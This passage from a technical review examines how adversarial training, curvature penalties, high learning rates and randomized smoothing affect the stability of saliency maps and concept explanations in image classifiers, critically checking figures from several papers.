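On the flower dataset, the overlap was 69.5%, compared with 66.3% for IG-SUM-NORM, and training took up to 20–25% longer. With either term alone, the overlap was about 68%. These small differences are hard to interpret, particularly because Sarkar and colleagues reprint the earlier figures as medians, while Chen and colleagues call them averages. The advantage over ordinary adversarial training was clearer on a larger network, where the overlap rose from 80.8% to 95.5% and accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.3%. These experiments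 used small datasets and networks that are small by current standards, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Why robust networks tend to have cleaner maps

Chen and colleagues noticed that their trained networks also produced maps closer to what people perceive in the image. Researchers had seen the same in networks trained only to resist attacks on predictions. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offer a geometric explanation. Suppose a linear classifier decides between two classes by the sign of $w \cdot x$. The distance from an image to the decision boundary is

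$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|} = \|x\| \, |\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient $w$. For the image (3, 4), the weights (1, 0) give a distance of 3. The weights (3, 4) give 5, the largest possible distance, and the gradient map is then a copy of the image. Moving the boundary away from the images therefore turns the map towards them.

Etmann and colleagues define the alignment between an image $x$ and its gradient map $\nabla S$ as $|x \cdot \nabla S| / \|\nabla S\|$. They prove that when $S$ is the difference between the top two class scores of a ReLU network without bias terms, the alignment equals a linear estimate of the image's distance to the decision boundary. In networks with bias terms, the two quantities are less closely related.

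They tested the idea on networks that they had made robust with a penalty on the loss gradient instead of adversarial training. Across versions of a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary. For handwritten digits, it rose and then levelled off. From image to image, alignment and distance were closely correlated in an example network for digits, but showed no visible correlation in the ImageNet networks. A robust network may therefore have better maps on average without having a better map for a given image.

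Alignment also does not guarantee that a map is comprehensible. A black pixel contributes nothing to $x \cdot \nabla S$, even if the absence of light there is evidence for the class, and shifting or rescaling the pixel values changes the product. A program that returned the input photograph as its map would achieve perfect alignment for any network. Sarkar and colleagues describe how an earlier training method that rewards resemblance between map and image fails when the object is darker than its surroundings, because it moves importance onto the bright background.

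Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, 2022) tested how far the benefit extends, using nine attribution methods and 12 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They checked whether the brightest part of each map fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. Adversarially trained networks did significantly better than normally trained ones with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP. The two groups did not differ significantly with Grad-CAM and its relatives, or with methods such as LIME that mask parts of the image. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy, from 76.2% to 56.3% for ResNet-50 and from 77.1% to 66.1% for DenseNet-161.

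The box test assumes that a network should use the object and not its background, so it measures agreement with human expectations. It doesn't show that the map is faithful, and it doesn't perturb the explanation. Someone who plans to deliver Grad-CAM maps therefore has little reason to expect adversarial training to make them clearer, although it might still make them more stable.

The link also seems to work in reverse. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on digits and CIFAR-10 to have small gradients that point in the same direction as a target map. This made the networks' predictions more robust, and smoother target maps made them more robust still. But the target maps came from an adversarially trained network, so the procedure still depends on adversarial training, and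 Noack and colleagues don't propose it as a practical defence.

### Lowering curvature directly

The curvature bound of Dombrowski and colleagues suggests two ways to stabilise an attribution map without attacking it during training. A developer can use softplus units with a low sharpness $\beta$ or add weight decay, which penalises large weights.

In a softplus network, these two measures partly come to the same thing. Multiplying a unit's input by a constant $c$ gives

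$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(cz) = c \, \mathrm{softplus}_{c\beta}(z)$$

so smaller weights have the same effect as smoother units, apart from a change of scale. In a ReLU network without bias terms, by contrast, shrinking every weight by the same factor only rescales the score. All the folds stay where they were, and the gradient keeps its direction everywhere. Weight decay can help such a network only by leading training to a different solution.

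Penalising the Hessian itself is more direct but expensive. For an image with 150,528 values, it has almost 23 billion entries, so one estimates its size without writing it out. If the entries of a random vector $v$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $\|Hv\|^2$ equals the sum of the squared entries of $H$. The product needs only two gradients:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla S(x + hv) - \nabla S(x)}{h}$$

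With a finite step $h$, this estimate also includes the jumps at any folds between the two points. Training must differentiate these gradients with respect to the weights, which requires more passes through the network.

A substitute that takes less computation is to penalise the squared length of the gradient. This reduces the curvature that the softmax adds to a log-probability, although it is not strictly a curvature penalty, because it also penalises a linear model for its slope. With two classes, one input $x$ and a difference of $z = wx$ between the class scores, the second derivative of the log-probability is $-p(1-p)w^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the class. At a given $p$, halving the slope $w$ reduces this curvature to a quarter.

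### Using a high learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues (May 2026) obtain a similar effect by changing only the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They call this implicit curvature regularisation. Suppose that a network has one weight $w$ and that its loss is $\tfrac12 a w^2$, where $a$ is the curvature with respect to the weight. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta a$. The weight settles at the minimum only if $a < 2/\eta$, and otherwise keeps jumping across it. The curvature must therefore be below 400 at a learning rate of 0.005 and below 4 at a rate of 0.5. A similar limit applies near the end of training to large networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples.

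This limits curvature with respect to the weights, whereas explanations depend on curvature with respect to the input. The two are connected because a layer multiplies its weights by its input. For a single unit $g(w \cdot x)$, the gradient is $g'x$ with respect to the weights and $g'w$ with respect to the input, so

$$\|\nabla_x S\| = \frac{\|w\|}{\|x\|} \, \|\nabla_w S\|$$

For a whole network, Mehrpanah and colleagues combine a similar inequality with the learning-rate limit to get an upper bound of roughly $2/(\eta c)$ on the input curvature. Here $c$ compares the size of each layer's activations with its weights and its sensitivity to the input. For the single unit, $c$ is $\|x\|^2/\|w\|^2$.

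They conclude that if $c$ does not fall, a higher learning rate leads to lower expected curvature. The argument has a gap, because a lower ceiling on curvature does not ensure lower curvature. If a higher rate lowered the ceiling from 10 to 5, the curvature could still rise from 1 to 4. The proof assumes that the distance below the ceiling shrinks as the rate rises, but this example satisfies that assumption, since the distance shrinks from 9 to 1. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. In a small network for digits, sensitivity fell steadily as the rate rose, and the effect appeared long before training finished.

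The developer trains the model with plain SGD at a series of learning rates, each several times the previous one, until training diverges. The developer then chooses one of the highest rates below that point that gives good validation accuracy. Training starts with a warm-up period and then continues until the loss reaches a preset threshold. For ResNet-50, the chosen rate was 0.5, a hundred times the baseline's 0.005.

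Vision transformers became unstable when all layers used the same high learning rate. The curvature for their last layer, which computes the class scores, grows with the squared length of the feature vector it receives, and these vectors tend to be long in transformers. To fix this, the last layer used a rate of 0.01 and the rest of the network used 0.1, while the baseline used 0.001 throughout.

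Mehrpanah and colleagues measure sensitivity by rescaling the gradient maps from before and after an attack to unit length and taking the distance between them. This distance ranges from 0 to 2, and a value of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees between the maps. They trained both networks from scratch on Imagenette, which has ten classes.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy | Transformer sensitivity | Training cost |
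|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | 1 |
| Smooth units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | 1 |
| Smooth units put in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 | 1 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | about 4 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | about 2 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 | about 2 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | 1 |

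The smooth units are softplus in ResNet-50 and GELU in the transformer. Sharpness-aware minimisation perturbs the weights instead of the input and trains against the worst nearby weights. The compute estimates of about 2 come from counting passes through the network.

For ResNet-50, the high learning rate gave nearly the accuracy of the gradient penalty and the same stability, with about a quarter of the computation. The sixfold improvement over the baseline is probably overstated. When Mehrpanah and colleagues used random perturbations, sensitivity fell only from 0.23 to 0.15. For the network trained at the high rate, random perturbations changed the attribution map more (0.15) than the search for the worst case did (0.10). A thorough search with the same perturbation budget would have found a change at least as large as the random one, so either the budgets differed or the search missed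 stronger perturbations. The search took ten steps of 0.01 within an L2 radius of 1, so if 0.01 is the step length, it covered at most a tenth of the radius.

The figures also have large standard deviations. For the high-rate ResNet-50, the mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so some maps must have moved much more than the average. The attack penalised changes in the log-probabilities with a weight of only 0.0001, which may have let some images change class.

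Two of the comparisons are biased towards the high learning rate. All the other methods ran at the low baseline rate because several diverged at higher ones. A developer who already trains at a high rate may therefore already have much of the benefit. The adversarial training was also very mild, with a budget for ResNet-50 of 0.0001, apparently on inputs rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, the common budget of 8/255 is at least 0.06, or 600 times as much. The table is therefore weak evidence about adversarial training at the strength people normally use.

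Results on smaller images were less consistent. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the high rate reduced the gradient map's sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24, while adversarial training reduced it to 0.18. Integrated gradients became slightly less stable, with sensitivity rising from 0.11 to 0.14. For a small transformer on STL10, which has little labelled training data, the gradient map's sensitivity barely fell, from 0.69 to 0.65. Even on Imagenette, the sensitivity of attention rollout, which combines the attention maps of all layers, rose from 0.12 to 0.35.

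### Steady maps that say nothing

The most stable ResNet-50 in the table had its ReLU units replaced with softplus after training. Its sensitivity was 0.00, but its accuracy was only 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Any stability score should therefore be reported with the model's accuracy.

Accuracy alone is not enough, because an accurate model can have maps that carry little information. In the softmax transformer trained on Imagenette at the low rate, attention had an average entropy of 5.26 out of a possible 5.27, so its maps were almost uniform. Their low sensitivity is partly due to having so little structure for a perturbation to change. Comparing maps of different photographs is a simple check for this problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that training raises the overlap between a map and its attacked version from 0.60 to 0.90. If the overlap between maps of unrelated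 photographs stays at 0.10, the maps have become more stable. If it rises from 0.10 to 0.85, most of the gain comes from maps that are now alike for every image.

Sarkar and colleagues also compared each map with that of an ordinarily trained network for the same image. On flowers, the rank correlation was 0.90 for their method, 0.80 for Chen and colleagues' method and 0.72 for adversarial training. A uniform map would do badly on this test, but a good map might too, because robust training is supposed to change what the network relies on, and a faithful map should then change as well. They also asked ten people which of the three methods' maps was truest to the object. For the flowers, seven chose the map from Sarkar and colleagues' method, which supports the claim that the maps are comprehensible but not that they are faithful.

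A developer can also test whether a map identifies pixels that matter to the model. The Deletion test blanks out the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks how fast the class probability falls, while Insertion adds them to a blank image. Nourelahi and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks scored better on Deletion with every type of attribution, and ordinary networks scored better on Insertion. The main reason seems to be confidence, which averaged 0.56 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 0.89 for the ordinary one. A less confident network has a lower probability curve, which improves its Deletion score and worsens its Insertion score regardless of the map. The developer therefore can't use these scores to tell which of two training methods produced the better maps, but can compare deleting pixels in the map's order with deleting them at random within one model. If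 the probability falls no faster with the map's order, the map is uninformative, even if it is stable.

### Choosing a training method

A high learning rate is the natural first option for a developer who trains a convolutional network from scratch and delivers gradient maps. It requires no attack, extra loss term or choice of budget, and it did not reduce accuracy on Imagenette. Finding the right rate takes several training runs, but developers usually do this search anyway. The theory covers plain SGD, not adaptive optimisers, which adjust the rate for each weight. Mehrpanah and colleagues also leave pretrained transformers, which many developers start from, to future work. If a high rate makes training diverge, a gradient penalty is the obvious alternative for developers with enough computing capacity, since it takes about four times the computation.

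Training on perturbed inputs makes more sense when the developer expects an attacker and can say what the attacker may change. It also protects the prediction, which matters if the attacker might change the class instead of the explanation. But it may not protect against other kinds of perturbation, and it can severely reduce accuracy, as it did for ResNet-50, which lost 20 points. In the tests by Nourelahi and colleagues, training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images avoided that loss, and ResNet-50 reached 77.3% accuracy. However, the maps were no better than those of the networks trained only on perturbed images.

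Ordinary adversarial training is a sensible baseline, since it produced most of the stability in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. Adding an attribution penalty requires computing second derivatives, so it should improve stability enough to justify the extra computation. A developer can test this by attacking both models with the same perturbation budget and enough steps to use it fully, then comparing the lowest attribution overlaps found.

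## Why adversarial training protects only against the perturbations it covers

Attacking two models with the same budget compares them on the kind of perturbation their training covered. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 in each pixel value may later receive a tilted photograph, a faded scan or an image in which an attacker has repainted a few pixels. Whether its explanations stay stable then depends on how well the training carries over to perturbations it did not cover.

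### Known and unknown perturbations

Li and colleagues distinguish known from unknown perturbations by what the model's designer has done. The designer chooses a perturbation $\delta_k$ and retrains the model $h$, adjusting its parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\|h(x;\theta) - h(x+\delta_k;\theta)\|$$

For the retrained model, $\delta_k$ is a known perturbation, and any other perturbation, $\delta_u \ne \delta_k$, is unknown.

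Taken literally, "any other" is too broad. If $\delta_k$ raises 1,000 pixel values by 8, then raising only 999 of them counts as an unknown perturbation, and so does $\delta = 0$, which leaves the photograph unchanged. Nobody would expect retraining to fail in either case. Li and colleagues elsewhere refer to types of perturbation, which is closer to what matters, but a type could be a norm, a budget, a transformation such as rotation, or a goal such as removing a concept. A model trained on L-infinity changes of up to 8 may well cope with changes of up to 10 but fail on a rotation, although both are unknown perturbations.

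The definition becomes usable if each type of perturbation is a set, such as all perturbations that change no value by more than 8. A perturbation is then known if it belongs to a set used in training. Anyone making a claim about unknown perturbations has to name both the set used in training and the kind of perturbation used in the test.

### The argument by premises

Li and colleagues argue that adversarial training fails to produce comprehensible explanations under unknown perturbations. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

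1. Adversarial training minimises the loss over a set of perturbations that the designer chooses.
2. Nothing in this objective rewards stability outside the set.
3. The set cannot include every kind of perturbation.
4. Covering several kinds at once costs some of the protection against each.

Premise 1 only describes the training objective. An example illustrates premise 2. Suppose that 100 pixels cover a crow's wing, each with a darkness of 1, and that a network computes its score for "black wing" as a weighted sum of these values. Network A gives one pixel a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0, while network B gives every pixel a weight of 0.01. Both scores are 1. If each pixel's darkness can fall by up to 0.2, both scores fall to 0.8 at worst, which is still above the threshold of 0.5. Training against this L-infinity perturbation therefore does not favor B over A.

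Suppose the attacker now has an L1 budget of 1, meaning the absolute changes in pixel darkness can sum to at most 1. Blanking out one pixel takes A's score to 0 and removes the concept, but B's score only falls to 0.99. Training against the first perturbation could have produced either network, so Premise 2 shows that protection outside the set is possible but depends on luck.

Adversarial training cannot cover every perturbation (premise 3), because for any two photographs of the same size, some perturbation turns one into the other. Covering them all would require a photograph of a crow and one of a dog to have the same explanation. The set of perturbations must therefore be limited, and it is difficult to include every harmless change, from film grain to a slight turn of the camera, while excluding the changes that matter.

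### What it costs to cover several kinds

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) offers two kinds of evidence for premise 4, a proof about artificial data and experiments on images. Both concern predictions rather than explanations.

The artificial data have two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the class most of the time, say in 95% of cases. The many weak features are mostly noise, but each has a mean shifted slightly towards the class. With 10,000 weak features, each might have a mean of 0.02 for class +1 and −0.02 for class −1, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the class, but the sign of the sum of all 10,000 gives the right class 97.7% of the time.

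An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.04 can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class, but can't flip the strong one. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can flip the strong feature between 1 and −1, but can hardly affect the sum of the weak ones, which is typically about 200 in magnitude. An input of class +1 under the L-infinity attack therefore has the same distribution as an input of class −1 under the L1 attack: the strong feature is usually +1 and the weak features have a mean of −0.02. Any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other, so a classifier's error averaged over the two attacks is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

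Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar but slightly weaker result for L-infinity noise combined with rotations and shifts. They point out that their data are much simpler than real data, so the proof shows that the conflict can be unavoidable but does not establish that it is for photographs.

The experiments on real images used CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale and an L1 budget of 2,000. The L1 budget could switch nearly 8 of an image's 3,072 values from 0 to 255. A network trained on the L-infinity attack classified 71.0% of the images correctly under that attack, but only 16.4% when the attacker could pick the more harmful of the two attacks for each image. Training on both attacks raised this to 61.1%. A network trained on the L1 attack alone reached 66.2% against that attack, so one network could have reached 66.2% against both if resisting one attack didn't make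 it harder to resist the other. Across the experiments, covering several kinds of perturbation usually lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Part of this loss of accuracy may come from a shortage of data. The networks trained on two kinds of attack reached 100% accuracy on the training images and fell short only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that these networks memorised more because they learned no features that withstand both attacks.

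Training on two kinds of perturbation separately doesn't cover mixtures of them either. A network trained on L-infinity noise and on rotations with shifts was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one kind. Its accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker noise with a smaller rotation and shift.

Training on several kinds of perturbation can also make a model look more robust than it is. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on handwritten digits against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks. The network learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most pixels in these images are black, so small changes to them had no effect and the gradient there was zero. Attacks that follow the gradient therefore failed, but attacks that need no gradient cut accuracy to about half.

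Computing time rises too, because each kind of perturbation needs its own search for the worst case. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the simple approaches multiply the computing time of adversarial training by the number of attacks.

Later research has reduced these problems without removing them. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues tested existing defences on ImageNet with attacks absent from training and found that the defences gave little protection. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) still describes the gains from multi-attack training, new loss functions, larger models and ensembles as limited, although it proposes an alternative, which is a reason to emphasise those limits. *Generalist++* (2025), which combines several separately trained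 learners, reports a more favourable result. Its models withstood blur, brightness changes and other image corruptions better than adversarially trained baselines, although neither had been trained on these corruptions.

### Attacks that edit the list of concepts

Concept bottleneck models are convenient for testing this argument on explanations, because one can count the named concepts that appear or vanish. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) devised three attacks on these models in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*. Each attack has an L-infinity budget and must preserve the predicted class.

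- Erasure pushes the score of a concept that is present below the threshold, usually 0.5.
- Introduction pushes the scores of absent concepts above it.
- Confounding does both at once.

In one example, an attack raises the score for bone spurs in a knee x-ray without changing the predicted severity of the arthritis. A doctor who trusts the explanation might prescribe drugs or surgery for a problem that doesn't exist.

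The number of concepts that cross the threshold is a poor search objective because most small changes don't affect it. Sinha and colleagues therefore use the concept scores. To erase a concept, each step changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers that concept's score while supporting the original class. The search stops when the concept disappears, the class changes or the budget runs out. The class often stays the same because it depends on many concepts, 112 in the bird model, so removing one still leaves plenty of evidence for the species.

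Their defence, robust concept learning, is adversarial training that searches for the perturbations that most worsen the concept predictions, instead of the class predictions. The model also trains on the original images. They combined the defence with two training schedules. In joint training, the concept predictor and the class predictor learn together. In hybrid training, only the concept predictor learns for the first half, and then both do. In a third schedule, sequential training, the concept predictor finishes training before the class predictor starts. They tested this schedule only without the defence.

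The following results are for CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. Overlap is the Jaccard similarity between the concepts before and after a confounding attack.

| Training | Erasure succeeded | Overlap after confounding | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 66% | 0.20 | 19% | 13% |
| Sequential | 56% | 0.23 | 24% | 7% |
| Hybrid | 59% | 0.25 | 21% | 11% |
| Robust, joint | 32% | 0.49 | 27% | 19% |
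| Robust, hybrid | 23% | 0.54 | 28% | 18% |

The best defence cut the success rate of erasure attacks from 66% to 23%, but it raised the share of birds the model misidentified from 19% to 28%. On knee x-rays, the success rate fell from 62% to 1%. Sinha and colleagues suspect that joint training makes concepts easier to attack because the learned concepts can then reflect chance correlations with the class.

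The size of the perturbations is uncertain. Sinha and colleagues give a budget of 0.2 for birds and 10 for x-rays, but also restrict pixel values to between 0 and 1. A change of 0.2 equals 51 levels on the usual 0–255 scale, which a viewer could easily notice, and a change of 10 is impossible because it exceeds the whole range. The erasure attack also took at most 1,000 steps of 0.0001, which add up to 0.1, so it could not have reached the 0.2 budget. Raising the budget to 0.4 should therefore have had no effect, but it increased the success rate against the joint model from 65% to 99%, so at least one of these settings must be misreported.

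For the robust hybrid model, the same increase in budget raised the success rate only from 23% to 31%. The defence also worked against attacks with a different goal from the one used in training. These attacks aimed to cause bad concept predictions in general and did not have to preserve the class. Protection therefore carried over to new goals and probably to larger budgets. But every attack in these experiments used the L-infinity norm, so the results can't show what happens with other kinds of perturbation.

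### Retraining on one perturbation and testing on another

Li and colleagues retrained eight concept-based models and measured how well each explanation agreed with written rules about concepts and classes, on a scale where 100 means complete agreement. The scores for the basic concept bottleneck model on CUB were as follows.

| Budget | Plain model, known | Plain model, unknown | Retrained model, known | Retrained model, unknown |
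|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 92.9 | 87.6 |
| 8 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 85.6 | 77.5 |
| 16 | 53.7 | 53.1 | 75.6 | 53.3 |
| 32 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 59.6 | 39.7 |

Before retraining, the basic model had trained on neither the "known" nor the "unknown" perturbation, and it scored nearly the same under both, so the unknown one isn't simply stronger. At a budget of 32, retraining added 20 points under the known perturbation and almost nothing under the unknown one. Across all eight models, the gain was 13 to 38 points under the known perturbation, while the score under the unknown one changed by between −2.0 and +2.3 points. Retraining also lowered the basic model's score on unperturbed photographs from 96.3 to 93.4.

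These results fit the argument suspiciously well. Li and colleagues don't explain how the unknown perturbation differs from the known one, or which norm the budget refers to. The two perturbations may have been quite similar, since they did the same damage to the plain model at every budget. If so, training that searched a whole L-infinity ball for the worst case would probably have given some protection against the unknown one. The lack of protection is easier to explain if each model was trained on one fixed perturbation, as the definition of $\delta_k$ suggests, because a network can learn to cancel a fixed pattern without becoming more stable in general. In that case, the experiment shows the weakness of training on a single perturbation but provides little evidence about training on a large set.

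The gap also looks wider in the rule-agreement score than in the number of wrong concepts. At a budget of 32, the retrained model got about 16 of 112 concepts wrong under the known perturbation (85.4% correct) and about 22 wrong under the unknown one (80.4% correct).

On a second dataset, of hospital patients' records, some protection did carry over. Retraining raised the basic model's score under the unknown perturbation from 30.7 to 40.8, and two other models gained about 9 points or more. But one model lost 8 points, so a developer could not have predicted the effect.

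### Whether a concept layer protects by itself

A concept layer might make adversarial training less necessary, because it forces the model to discard details that don't affect any concept. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two findings that had seemed contradictory. Rasheed and colleagues found that concept layers made class predictions more robust, while Sinha and colleagues found that the concepts were fragile. These findings are compatible, because an attack can change many concepts without changing the predicted class.

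Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with a concept model built on the same network. They perturbed an image generator with its own concept layer rather than perturbing pixels. They could add noise to the generator's input code, which varies the whole image smoothly, or flip individual concepts, such as wing colour, before the generator produced the image.

Under random perturbations of bird images, the concept model was slightly less stable than the ordinary classifier. Flipping one concept changed the predicted species for 45.0% of images with the concept model and 42.7% with the ordinary classifier. After correction for multiple tests, only the difference for five flipped concepts was statistically significant (80.1% against 77.7%). Under deliberate attacks, the concept model was more robust when the attack altered the input code and less robust when it altered the concepts.

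Stability depended more on the task than on the concept layer. On a dataset of ten easily distinguished classes, both the concept model and the ordinary one were almost perfectly stable under noise. Adding classes unlike the existing ones left predictions more stable than adding similar ones. Using more concepts did not reliably help. With 27 concepts, the concept model was slightly more stable than the ordinary one under the largest number of flips (9.29% of predictions changed, against 9.42%), and with 36 it was slightly less stable (3.11% against 2.65%).

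A changed prediction isn't always an error in this set-up, because if the generator turns a black wing red, another species may be the correct answer. The experiments used generated images and concept layers added to already trained networks, with no attacks on pixels, so they don't show how a concept model trained from scratch would perform on a perturbed photograph. But they are a reason not to count the concept layer itself as a defence.

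Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, credit only two of ten concept-based designs with robustness to perturbations, and both are versions of the concept embedding model. Saralajew and colleagues found that this model's concept scores barely changed when they covered the relevant part of the bird. The model may therefore be stable partly because it ignores the evidence that the concept is supposed to describe.

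### How far protection carries over

One objection to the argument by premises is that designers don't list perturbations one by one. An L-infinity ball contains infinitely many perturbations, including any sensor noise, faint pattern or not-yet-invented attack that changes no value by more than the budget. If the search during training is thorough, the model has trained on the worst of them. This objection works against the literal definition of an unknown perturbation, under which almost everything in the ball would count as unknown.

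Adversarial training can also give some protection against perturbations outside the ball used in training. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, the L-infinity attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0%, while the network trained only on L1 attacks kept an accuracy of 53.4%. But this protection can be weak or absent. The network trained on rotations and shifts also scored 0% under the L-infinity attack.

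Enlarging the perturbation ball is not a general solution. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some pixel values by 255, the full range, so an L-infinity ball large enough to include this shift would include every possible image.

A different objection is that methods that reduce curvature don't involve any attack. If the gradient changes slowly as the input changes, the saliency map can change only a limited amount, whatever the direction of the perturbation. Mehrpanah and colleagues' high learning rate, for instance, made maps steadier under both random noise and attack. But the change in the gradient can grow with the length of the perturbation. On a 0–1 scale, changing all 150,528 values of an image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 12. A shift of the whole image that changed the values by 0.2 on average would have a length of about 78, so the same curvature would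 allow the gradient to change more than six times as much. Low curvature therefore protects against small perturbations of many kinds, but much less against large ones that a viewer would hardly notice.

For concept explanations, the slope of the concept scores matters more than their curvature, because the scores themselves are the explanation. To stop a score of 0.9 from falling below 0.5, a developer has to limit how steeply it can fall as the input changes.

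*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) challenges premise 3 more directly by changing what the budget measures. Its training limits the perceptual distance between two images, as estimated by LPIPS, which compares the activations they produce in a neural network. A slight rotation or change of tint can greatly alter many pixel values and still count as small. The paper presents this as, to its authors' knowledge, the first adversarial training method that generalizes to unforeseen kinds of attack without refusing to classify some inputs. The designer has to specify how different two images may look, but doesn't have to list kinds of perturbation.

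Even so, the distance measure determines which images the set includes, and an attacker can look for images where the measure is inaccurate. The method also needs a good model of human perception, which exists for photographs but has no obvious equivalent for a patient record or a loan application. Finally, the method protects predictions, and to protect explanations it would have to search within the same perceptual distance for the image that changes the explanation most.

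Another option is to clean the input before it reaches the model. The best version of *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which does this, correctly classified 65.1% of CIFAR-10 images under L1 attacks and 73.6% under L2 attacks, both of which count as unseen in that test. However, the explanation then describes the cleaned image, so if cleaning removes a faint but real sign of disease from a scan, the saliency map can't highlight it.

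Because carry-over varies so much, a developer has to measure it by keeping at least one kind of perturbation out of training and using it only for testing. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) does this for predictions, with four attacks in each of three norms and a set of common image corruptions. The same design works for explanations if the developer measures the overlap between explanations instead of accuracy. According to the guide, for networks trained from scratch, robustness to artificial corruptions is only weakly correlated with robustness to natural changes in the data. The held-out test for a medical model should therefore include real disturbances, such as repeat scans of the same patients on a second machine.

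## Smoothing explanations and proving how far they can change

A certificate is a proof of how far an explanation can change under any perturbation within a stated limit, whereas a held-out test measures the change only for the perturbations tried. Several certificates for attributions developed from averaging the attribution over many noisy copies of the input, a simple technique that needs no retraining.

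### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and takes the mean:

$$\bar\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[\phi(x + \eta)\big]$$

The gradient of the score $S = \max(3a + b,\; a + 3b)$ jumps between (3, 1) and (1, 3) at the line $a = b$. At (1.01, 1.00), adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature leaves $a$ larger than $b$ in 52.8% of the noisy copies. The average gradient is 0.528 times (3, 1) plus 0.472 times (1, 3), or about (2.06, 1.94). At the mirror-image point (1.00, 1.01), it is about (1.94, 2.06). Smoothing reduces the distance between the two explanations from 2.83 to 0.16, which nearly eliminates both the reversal and the information about which feature counts more at each point.

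How much information the noise destroys depends on its width compared with the distance to the fold.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Map at (1.01, 1.00) | Map at (1.50, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 0.01 | (2.52, 1.48) | (3.00, 1.00) |
| 0.1 | (2.06, 1.94) | (3.00, 1.00) |
| 1 | (2.01, 1.99) | (2.28, 1.72) |

With $\sigma = 0.1$, the map changes only near the fold, where the plain gradient was least useful. For a change of 0.1 in $a$ at (1.01, 1.00), the smoothed gradient predicts a change of 0.21 in the score, which is the mean of the actual rise (0.30) and the actual fall (0.12). With $\sigma = 1$, the map is also wrong at (1.50, 1.00), where the score is linear within a distance of 0.35.

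A smooth maximum has almost the same effect. Replacing the ReLU in $S = a + 3b + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$ with softplus gives

$$\frac{\partial S_\beta}{\partial a} = 1 + \frac{2}{1 + e^{-\beta(a-b)}}$$

and with $\beta = 12$ the gradient at (1.01, 1.00) is again (2.06, 1.94). The slope of softplus equals the probability that $a - b$ stays positive after the addition of logistic noise, whose bell-shaped distribution resembles the Gaussian. One gradient of the softened function therefore does the work of many noisy copies. In a deep network the match is only approximate, and softening a trained network can ruin its predictions, as it did for the ResNet-50 whose accuracy fell to 10%.

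Averaging over noisy copies also reintroduces variation between runs, because each run uses a finite sample. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) gives 50 copies as the suggested setting for SmoothGrad. With that setting and $\sigma = 0.1$, about three in ten runs at (1.01, 1.00) would rank $b$ above $a$. Getting the order right in 95% of runs would take about 850 copies.

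### From an average to a guarantee

Perturbing the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the average of any bounded quantity can change only a little. Levine and colleagues make this exact for a score $h$ that always lies between 0 and 1. Let $\bar h$ be its average over the noise and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Then

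$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\bar h(x+\delta)) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar h(x))\big| \le \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}$$

The proof extends *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which gave the first tight guarantee of this type for predicted classes. The proof holds for any network. The worst case is a score that jumps from 0 to 1 across a plane perpendicular to $\delta$.

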